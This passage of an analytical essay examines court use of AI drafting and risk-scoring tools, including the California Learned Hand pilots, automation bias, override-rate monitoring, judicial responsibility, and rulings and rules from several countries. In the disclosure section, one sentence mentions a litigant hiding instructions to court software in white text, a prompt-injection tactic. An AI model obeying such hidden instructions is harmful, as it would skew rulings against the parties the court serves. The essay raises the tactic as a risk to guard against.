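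The proposal sensibly goes beyond warnings, but Gulyamov's claim that the training would reduce automation bias is still a hypothesis. He developed the proposal from Uzbek legislation, earlier research and psychological theory, and the methods he lists don't include a trial with judges. The academy could test the claim by having all its first students review the same closed cases with known errors, half of them before the course and half after it.

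Courts elsewhere also encourage training. *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, lists an AI literacy strategy among the foundations a court should build before its first project. According to the guide, Arizona requires human review of all AI-generated material but only encourages training. Law360's *How Judges Can Face 'Fear Of The Unknown' In Using AI* describes a new guide from judges and academics on using AI in cases.

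In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* recommends public guidelines for judges, which courts could reinforce through training. It notes that New South Wales already directs its judges to verify any research done by generative AI. To do this well, a judge needs to know what the software tends to get wrong.

These documents show that courts take training seriously, but they are not evidence that training reduces over-reliance. Many judges may have had no training, since nearly half of the federal judges in the Northwestern University survey said their court administration had provided none.

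### The California pilots

Two California courts are introducing the drafting software Learned Hand in stages. The table draws on CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times.

| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pilot began in February 2026 | Agreement signed in February 2026 |
| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
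| Price | About $314,000, with the pilot running into early 2027 | $10,000 |
| Main use | Research, summaries and drafts of tentative rulings | Research memos, but no tentative rulings |
| Evaluation | Quarterly, by the standards for law clerks and research attorneys | No set criteria for expansion |

The Los Angeles contract includes a roadmap for extending the tool to criminal, family and probate work. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that the tool won't move beyond civil cases "until the court leadership is comfortable". A spokesperson said the court expects of the tool what it expects of a clerk, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. These are reasonable criteria, but they don't set a limit on the number of unsound memos. Officials wouldn't describe in detail how they will decide whether the tool is safe for criminal and family cases.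 In Riverside, the chief executive said the main question for now is whether the tool helps staff.

It is also unclear whether the Los Angeles judges use the tool on live cases. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit each draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling, which suggests live use. But in May, a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions it has already decided, and that it is "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool. The contract allows testing on live cases. Perhaps the court narrowed the pilot after officials spoke to the Times, or perhaps they were describing what they planned to do later.

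A pilot that uses decided motions can't harm a litigant, and the judge can compare the tool's draft with the earlier ruling. But if she remembers the outcome, the draft can't influence her as it would in a new case, so the pilot won't show much about over-reliance. The court could avoid this problem by giving judges motions that a colleague decided.

Riverside's restriction to memos looks more cautious, although a memo can also influence a judge who hasn't formed a view. The plans for expansion there focus on workload. In emails that CalMatters obtained, Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, proposed starting with a common civil motion and then expanding quickly, and asked the court to list the motions "that generate the most pain". For criminal cases, court officials suggested those with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. Judges need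 the most help with these files, but a missed page in them could also do the most harm, and their summaries take the longest to check.

The Los Angeles contract covers motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after conviction. It also permits use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge recalled the two leaders of the court's criminal branch telling colleagues over lunch that the tool could draft tentative decisions on these petitions. Slayton and Klapper deny that the court plans to use it this way. Klapper says a module for the petitions would have to be developed with the court and evaluated for bias.

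Judges should have a say before the court uses the tool for a new type of case. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, told CalMatters that until recently she hadn't known the tool might be used beyond civil cases. Ethical rules keep judges out of contract negotiations, but they don't seem to prevent a committee of judges from approving each stage of the rollout afterwards.

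In Learned Hand's announcement of the pilot, Klapper said the court had put the company through "a rigorous evaluation". The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but as of May it had published no results, and neither court appears to have published any since. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, a legal AI company, has bought Learned Hand. The software doesn't have to change as a result, but the courts should ask whether it will.

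### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

The override rate is the easiest figure for a court to collect once judges are using a tool. But it has the same weakness as the agreement rate, because a judge who catches the tool's errors can have the same override rate as one who rejects good advice and accepts bad advice.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), most overrides of an AI's advice were mistakes. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The published figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, while participants made the right choice about whether to follow it 64% of the time. When participants saw more detailed advice with explanations, the share of right choices rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but they had mainly become more willing to accept advice, not better at telling good advice from bad. The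 proportion of mistaken overrides will be different in a court, where the tool and the people are different.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because judges who override 1% of recommendations may have an excellent tool or may be signing the recommendations without reading them.

Changes in the override rate are more informative, particularly for a single issue. If Los Angeles judges adopted a stricter hearsay rule and the assistant still applied the old one, overrides on sworn evidence should rise. If overrides fell steadily while the tool performed no better in tests, the judges might be checking its recommendations less. In either case, someone has to read the files to find the cause.

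Rates for individual judges need particular care because each is based on few recommendations. If a judge's long-run rate is 10%, her rate over 50 recommendations could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. In a group of twenty judges, one or two would probably look unusual by chance.

### A monitoring routine

The routine below is a proposal that draws on research about how people rely on advice. Its numbers are examples, and courts would have to test whether it works.

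| Check | When | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates by issue and by judge | Every month | Sudden changes that need an explanation |
| Second review of accepted recommendations | 300 random files every quarter | Errors that the judge and the tool both missed |
| Cases decided without the tool | A random 2% of files | The tool's influence, and how well judges work alone |
| Repeat of the original tests | After any change to the model, protocol, law or common forms | New errors |
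| Decision on suspension | When errors pass a limit set in advance | Whether the court should stop using all or part of the tool |

The second reviewer shouldn't see the recommendation or the first judge's decision, since either could influence her. At the pace of the law students who labelled the Los Angeles cases, reviewing 300 files would take about 70 hours, so four such reviews a year would take 280. If the assistant saved the court's attorneys about 90 seconds a file, as it did for the students in the trial, the court would gain roughly 750 hours on 30,000 requests. The reviews would take more than a third of the time saved, and a court should account for this when it budgets for the savings.

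If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 300 files, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 300 wrong orders among 30,000.

The court can measure the tool's influence by comparing decisions on files with and without a recommendation, as researchers did in Dane County. The software should still run on the files without one, with its output hidden from the judge, and an attorney should check any serious flag before the judge signs.

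Retesting has to cover changes the court didn't make. Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its behaviour could change when any of the three companies updates a model. The contract should require notice of each update and let the court keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. Testers should compare the findings file by file, because an update that corrects 20 errors and introduces 20 others leaves overall accuracy unchanged. After a change in the law, experts also have to update the expected answers for the old test files, or the test will count correct answers as errors.

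Someone has to be responsible for this work, and the NCSC guide recommends a governance committee that authorises AI projects and monitors compliance. It suggests including judges, technical experts, clerks and outsiders such as community representatives. Before the tool goes into use, when nobody yet depends on it, such a committee could set the limits for suspending it.

If the committee is willing to tolerate errors in 1% of accepted recommendations, it would expect about three errors in a sample of 300. The table shows how often a sample would reach each of two possible limits.

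| Errors found in 300 files | If the true error rate is 1% | If the true error rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more | 8% of samples | 55% of samples |
| Eight or more | 1% of samples | 26% of samples |

A limit of eight would rarely lead the committee to suspend a sound tool, but it would usually fail to detect a doubling of the error rate. The committee could investigate at six and suspend at eight. For the most serious defects, it may want a stricter limit, with a separate sample of files that contain them.

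Some events should lead to suspension after a single occurrence, such as an invented case in a signed order or an update the company didn't disclose. The court can sometimes suspend only part of the tool. If the Los Angeles assistant started misreading payment dates, for example, the court could stop using it for that one requirement. The court should also review the orders judges signed since the tool last passed its tests, because the people affected may not know that anything went wrong.

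### Pressure to conform

A judge who knows that the court counts her overrides may start to avoid them. If a monthly chart shows that she departs from the tool twice as often as her colleagues, she may hesitate to do so again, even if nobody criticises her and she has been catching errors that the others miss. A target for overrides would be worse, since she could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

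No study described here has tested this kind of chart on judges, so the risk is conjecture. It is plausible, though, because some bail judges more often followed recommendations to detain just before an election.

A court needs figures on individual judges to detect one who approves every recommendation, or who follows the tool for some groups of defendants and not others, as judges did in Virginia. Some lawyers would prefer that courts not collect these figures. A possible compromise is to give each judge her own figures in confidence and give court leaders only totals by issue. If the second reviews find repeated errors in a judge's files, a senior judge with no power over her assignments or promotion could discuss them with her. Those reviews should count clear mistakes, such as a missed payment date, but not a sentence the reviewer would have made two months shorter.

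### Loss of skill

A judge who always starts from a list of cited pages may get worse at searching a file herself. This would weaken the main protection against the tool's errors, because she needs that skill to notice a page missing from the list. The effect could be greater for people who never learned to work without the tool. In Riverside, the research attorneys use the tool for memos they would otherwise research and draft themselves.

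Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, raised a similar concern about lawyers in a September 2026 order. According to Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), he warned that relying too much on AI may stunt young lawyers' development, and suggested they might write the first draft themselves. The law firm adds that a lawyer needs experience to recognise what an AI-generated argument leaves out. If she no longer gets that experience from research and drafting, her review becomes a weaker safeguard.

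This argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that judges lose skill. CalMatters cites a 2025 MIT study as finding that AI models can reduce critical thinking and brain activity, but thinking less while using a tool doesn't mean being unable to decide without it. Judges also don't inevitably grow more dependent, at least on risk scores, which Virginia judges appeared to use less over time.

A court can check whether judges become less accurate in cases they decide without the tool, provided experts establish the right answers for those cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%, it would need about 900 decisions from each period. One judge won't produce that many, so the court would have to combine results from several. If each of the seven findings in a debt file counts as a decision, 130 files from each period might be enough, though the court might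 need somewhat more because errors in the same file often have a common cause.

The court can protect its newest staff before that result is in. It could have new research attorneys write their memos without the software for the first few months, and then compare their work with its drafts. They would also learn where the software tends to go wrong.

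## Assigning responsibility for the decision

Courts that adopt these tools usually promise that the judge remains responsible for the decision. Suppose the Los Angeles assistant misses the bounced payment on page 38, and a judge signs a default judgment on a debt that is too old to sue on. The company then takes money from the defendant's wages. This mistake raises at least four questions.

1. Who had the legal power to decide? The judge did. Neither the software nor the attorney who ran it could have entered the judgment.
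2. Who has to give reasons? The judge does, wherever the law requires reasons. (Default judgments often come with hardly any.)
3. Who can correct the error? The judge or an appeal court can usually set a judgment aside if someone asks in time. But the defendant may not realise that the bank statement matters. If the software made the same mistake in 200 other files, the judge has no way of telling which ones.
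4. Who answers for the faulty tool? An American judge generally can't be sued for damages over a judicial decision, even a badly mistaken one. The developer has a contract with the court, not with the defendant.

The promise determines who decides and who gives reasons. It doesn't require anyone to find the other 200 defendants, repair the software or compensate the people it harmed.

### England and Wales

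Sir Colin Birss issued the English judiciary's position statement on AI on October 9, 2026. Its central rule is that a judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Legal Cheek adds that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion.

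The statement also makes a steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, responsible for the tools. The group must assess the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. A judge who keeps finding misread dates can report them to the group.

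This is much better than leaving each judge to deal with a faulty product alone. But the group is the "sole route" for overseeing the tools and also receives concerns about them, so the people who approved a tool may also hear the complaints about it. Reporting a fault also doesn't reopen the cases it has already affected.

The statement complements older guidance, which is stricter about reading. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, should discuss AI use with the clerks and assistants who work for them, and "must always read the underlying documents". Judges who follow the reading rule can't use a summary in place of the file, so the summary saves them less time. An immigration judge with two weeks to deliver a decision may be tempted to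 read the summary closely and skim the rest. If she misses something, she is at fault under the rule, even though she didn't set the deadline.

The High Court of Gujarat, in India, is much stricter. Its 2026 policy bans the use of AI to compose a judgment, even if a judge reviews the text afterwards, according to The New Indian Express' *Gujarat HC announces new AI policy, prohibits its use in decision-making*. The policy also bans using AI to sort or classify evidence, which would rule out the Los Angeles assistant. Courts may still use AI to research legal principles. A ban like this avoids many arguments about whether a judge's review was real, but courts also lose help with finding defects that overworked staff miss.

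### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer as well as on the court. Its list of high-risk uses, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to "a concrete set of facts". Having a judge approve the output doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk category, since the European Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

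The classification depends on what the software does and when. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples, including these four.

| What the software does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts small-claims decisions, or payment orders for undisputed debts | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Finds similar past cases and prepares text for the decision based on their outcomes | High-risk |
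| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it doesn't address | Exempt, if it doesn't suggest the answers |
| Searches the evidence and builds a chronology without evaluating it | Not high-risk |

The Los Angeles assistant would probably count as high-risk if a European court used it, because a finding of "Satisfied" applies a legal requirement to the facts of a file. Software that only listed the payment dates probably wouldn't. The law therefore gives developers a reason to build tools that leave the conclusion to the judge. But such a list can omit an important page, and its developer would not have to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

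The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. The developer must design the system to make this possible, and the court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 delayed them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq lists systems used in the administration of justice among those affected. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, explains that the amendment also clarified the scope of a grace period that may cover some tools already on the market by that date.

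Even then, the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a judge more than four minutes for each file. An inspector would also struggle to prove that a judge was unaware of the bias. And a judge who follows a recommendation because she fears blame, as some bail judges seem to, may be aware that she is doing so.

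### California

Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, required every court that allows generative AI to have its own policy on it by December 15 of that year. The policy must ban staff and judges from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct any errors in it.

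An important gap in the rule is that it covers judges only when they act outside their adjudicative role, though it covers court staff for any purpose. When a judge uses AI to decide a case, an advisory standard (10.80) applies instead, with similar content but "should" in place of "must". A research attorney who drafts a memo with Learned Hand therefore has a duty to verify it under her court's policy, while the judge who turns the memo into a ruling is only advised to verify it. The council presumably wanted to protect judicial independence. Judges' ordinary ethical duties still limit what they can sign.

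The rule also covers only generative AI, so a court can comply with it and have no policy on risk scores.

### A score the defendant couldn't examine

Appeal courts have had to decide how much a tool may influence a decision before it stops being the judge's own. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

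The company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. He also argued that the judge hadn't sentenced him as an individual because the judge relied on data about groups, and he objected to the use of gender in the calculation.

The court upheld the sentence but set conditions on the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also warn judges about the scores' limits, including the secret formula, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin at the time, and concerns that such tools rate minority defendants as high-risk too often.

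The requirement for independent reasons is the most useful part of the ruling, because an appeal court can check those reasons against the record. The court also gave weight to the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may well have been right, but nobody could test that claim. The written warnings have a similar weakness, since a judge learns from them that scores can be wrong but not how to find out whether the score in her case is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

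The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling still stands in Wisconsin but doesn't bind other states. The same year, the Kansas Court of Appeals required more access for defendants. In *State v. Walls*, it held that a judge had violated a defendant's right to due process by refusing to let him see the complete risk assessment used to set his probation conditions.

### When the score is the decision

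In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond who had formally made a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency replied, in essence, that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

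The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. If the law had applied only to the bank's final step, the applicant could have been left without legal protection, because the bank may not have known how the agency calculated the score and the agency could have denied making any decision.

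The judgment is about credit and doesn't prohibit judges from using risk scores. But its reasoning matters if judges approve nearly everything a tool proposes, because a signature at the end wouldn't necessarily prove that a person had made the decision. It is hard to tell when a judge "draws strongly" on a recommendation, since a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that the tool influenced the judge.

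In February 2025, the same court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process their data. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. This approach would help a defendant in Loomis's position much more than a general warning, although different rules apply to criminal cases in the EU.

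### A Colombian judge's questions to ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in judgment T-323 of 2024. The case concerned an autistic boy whose family wanted his health insurer to waive charges for his treatment. A lower court ruled in the boy's favour, and an appeal judge in Cartagena upheld that decision in January 2023. His ruling included several questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from paying for therapy, which was close to the issue he had to decide.

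The Constitutional Court found that the judge hadn't handed over his role to ChatGPT, because he used it after he had reached and justified his decision, and so there was no violation of due process. But it held that judges may not replace their own reasoning with AI, and that they must verify its output and be open about using it. The court also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which that body did in December 2024.

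This ruling makes the order of events legally important. If the judge had asked ChatGPT first and then written reasons to support its answer, the text of his ruling might have looked much the same. The order is hard to establish afterwards unless the court keeps a record, such as a dated provisional view that the judge entered before opening the software.

### The orders that two federal judges withdrew

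Two American cases from 2025 are often cited as examples of judges trusting AI too much. In June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A defence lawyer then pointed out that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, and Neals withdrew it. In July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. He replaced it with a corrected order that reached the same result.

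Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy, and that the opinion was a draft released by mistake before the usual review. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant to compile public information from the court file. The court then published an early draft before its normal review, which includes checking the citations.

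These accounts don't show that either judge had automation bias, because in both cases the review that should have caught the errors hadn't happened. The letters don't establish how much of the drafts each judge read himself. The intern or the clerk may have trusted the software too much, but nothing in the letters suggests that the software proposed the outcome of either case.

In a way this is worse for the promise that the judge remains responsible, because the orders went out in the judges' names without the review that the promise depends on, and opposing lawyers had to find the errors. Neals responded with a written AI policy. Wingate added a second independent review of drafts, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. These steps should help with invented citations. A court could also set its filing system to hold every order until the judge personally confirms the final version.

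In February 2026, India's Supreme Court took a harsher view of a trial court order that cited fake AI-generated judgments. It said such a decision "is not an error in the decision-making" but would amount to misconduct, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. The threat of discipline gives judges a strong reason to check citations, but also perhaps to hide their use of AI, and it does little to prevent errors that even a careful judge would miss.

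### Whether human review only absorbs the blame

Some critics think the promise of human review does harm because it makes a tool look safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then help legitimise faulty or controversial tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

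The other part of the criticism is about blame. Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that she barely controls, and so protects the system as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In the debt case, an investigator would find the judge's signature on the order and a link to the file on her screen, and could easily conclude that she should have read page 38. The investigation might not cover the people who chose the software, set the search to retrieve ten pages and allowed four minutes for each file.

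Supporters of human review can reply that judges do use their power to disagree. Commissioners in Dane County often departed from the risk tool's recommendations, and the tool alone would probably have required bail needlessly more often than they did. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too broad for courts, at least for risk scores when the judge has other information.

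They can also point out that a judge has more protection than someone watching a machine. She can refuse to use the recommendation or ask for a hearing, and an appeal court can reverse her if her reasons are poor. This is a good reply for a contested case with lawyers on both sides, but it is much less convincing for a default judgment, where the judge may write no reasons and the defendant usually isn't there to appeal.

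Another reply is that the tool should be compared with what courts already do. The Los Angeles judges were signing defective judgments under heavy time pressure before the assistant existed, and they were already responsible for them. If software catches some of those defects, fewer people lose cases they should have won, even if the judge's review is as hurried as before. This is a strong argument for using the software, but it doesn't show that the judge has made the decision. A court that relies on this argument should admit that the benefit comes from the tool.

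Green proposes moving the burden from individuals to institutions. An agency would have to show that a tool is suitable and that people can oversee it as planned before the public or its representatives approve it. The campaign group JUSTICE wants everyone who uses AI in the justice system to have a duty to act responsibly. This duty would include pausing or stopping a tool that poses significant risks to human rights or the rule of law, according to Legal Futures' *AI users in justice system should be under duty to act responsibly*.

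A court could put much of this into its contract and its own rules. The developer would have to report a fault within a few days and list the files it may have affected. A named court official would have the power to suspend the tool and the duty to arrange a review of those files. Reviewing 200 files would take about 47 hours at the pace of the students who labelled the Los Angeles cases, and the contract could make the developer pay for it. The judge would still be responsible for her decision, but the developer and the official would also be responsible for their own duties.

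### Whether to tell the parties

Parties can't challenge a recommendation they don't know about. If the company in the debt case knew that software had found no sworn declaration, it could point to the page the software missed. Disclosure also helps lawyers notice when several judges make the same mistake because they use the same product. And people may reasonably want to know whether a machine proposed the result of their case, even if the result was right.

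On the other side, judges have never had to disclose which clerk wrote the first draft or what searches they ran. A disclosure requirement could lead to appeals about the software even when the decision was plainly correct. It could also produce a standard sentence at the end of every order, from which the parties would learn nothing. If the disclosure were detailed, a debt company that knew exactly what the software checks for could write its files to pass. It might even hide instructions to the software in white text on a white page, which the English guidance warns judges about.

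The comparison with clerks and searches works for some uses of AI but not for others. Birss thought that lawyers who use AI to search documents received from the other side needn't disclose it, any more than they would explain a word search, unless someone makes a claim that depends on the method, such as that these are the only important documents (speech quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights*). The same distinction would suit judges. An order that cites a payment date on page 38 doesn't depend on how the judge found the page. But if the judge relied on software to search the file, a statement in the order that the file contains no sworn declaration does depend on the search method.

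Current rules vary widely.

- In England and Wales, judges aren't generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. They may, however, ask a litigant without a lawyer whether a chatbot helped write a document and what checks the litigant made.
- In California, court policies must require disclosure only when a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output. One edited sentence might be enough to avoid it.
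- Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, asks judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The New Jersey Judiciary (2024) promises "appropriate requirements of disclosure" in its state courts.
- In Brazil, a 2025 resolution lets the judge choose whether to mention generative AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically. This may partly explain why most of the Brazilian judges who use AI never disclose it in their documents.
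- Draft guidelines published by the Council of Europe would require courts to be transparent about using generative AI to draft decisions.
- From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require those who use high-risk systems to help make decisions about people to inform them.

A sensible rule would require judges to disclose when software proposed a finding, a response or an outcome in the case, but not when it corrected spelling or ran an ordinary search. Brazil's internal log is a good addition because it lets the court audit cases in which a judge disclosed nothing. Disclosure alone does little for most people sued over debts in Los Angeles, because they never respond to the lawsuit and may never read the order.

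### A record for one case

The table shows a possible record for the debt case. In this version, the software flags a minor defect in the address but misses the bounced payment, which the judge finds.

| Entry | Example | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | No sworn evidence for the debtor's address | Parties and appeal court |
| Other finding | Time limit "Satisfied": last payment March 2021, complaint, page 2 | Parties and appeal court |
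| Protocol version | Version 3, approved by the court's judges on June 1, 2026 | Parties and appeal court |
| Software version | Exact model, instructions and search settings | Court's auditors, and an appeal court if the tool is in dispute |
| Recommendation | Let the company amend its request | Parties and appeal court |
| Evidence checked | Complaint, page 2; bank statement, page 38 | Everyone, in the order itself |
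| Decision | Request refused | Everyone, in the order itself |
| Reasons | The March 2021 payment bounced. The last payment to clear was in May 2020, and the company sued in February 2025, after the four-year limit. | Everyone, in the order itself |

The software can fill in everything above the evidence, and the judge should write the rest herself. If that takes two minutes per request, a court with 30,000 requests a year would need 1,000 hours for it. The court might therefore require the full record only for refusals, decisions that depart from the recommendation, and a random sample of other cases.

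The parties need the evidence and the reasons so they can respond to them. For example, the company might have a record showing that the March payment cleared on a second attempt, but it will know to produce that record only if the order mentions page 38. The appeal court needs the recommendation as well if a party claims that the judge simply adopted it.

The judge's private notes and any provisional view should normally stay confidential. Judges change their minds while they work, and they would probably stop recording honest first impressions if lawyers could quote those impressions on appeal. The court could keep provisional views under seal for its own research and release one only if an appeal depends on whether the judge decided before seeing the recommendation.

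The judge's reasons have to support the decision without the recommendation. "Refused because the assistant marked the time limit as not satisfied" fails this test because an appeal court can't tell from the assistant's mark whether the law was applied correctly. It can check a reason that cites the bank statement on page 38, which shows whether the payment bounced. Independent reasons also make a faulty tool easier to deal with. If the court discovers that the software has been misreading dates for a month, orders based on evidence such as the bank statement can stand, and the court only needs to review those based on the software's findings.

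A judge could still ask a language model to write convincing reasons for a result the model had proposed. The entry for evidence makes this a little harder to hide, because a colleague can ask her what is on a page cited there.
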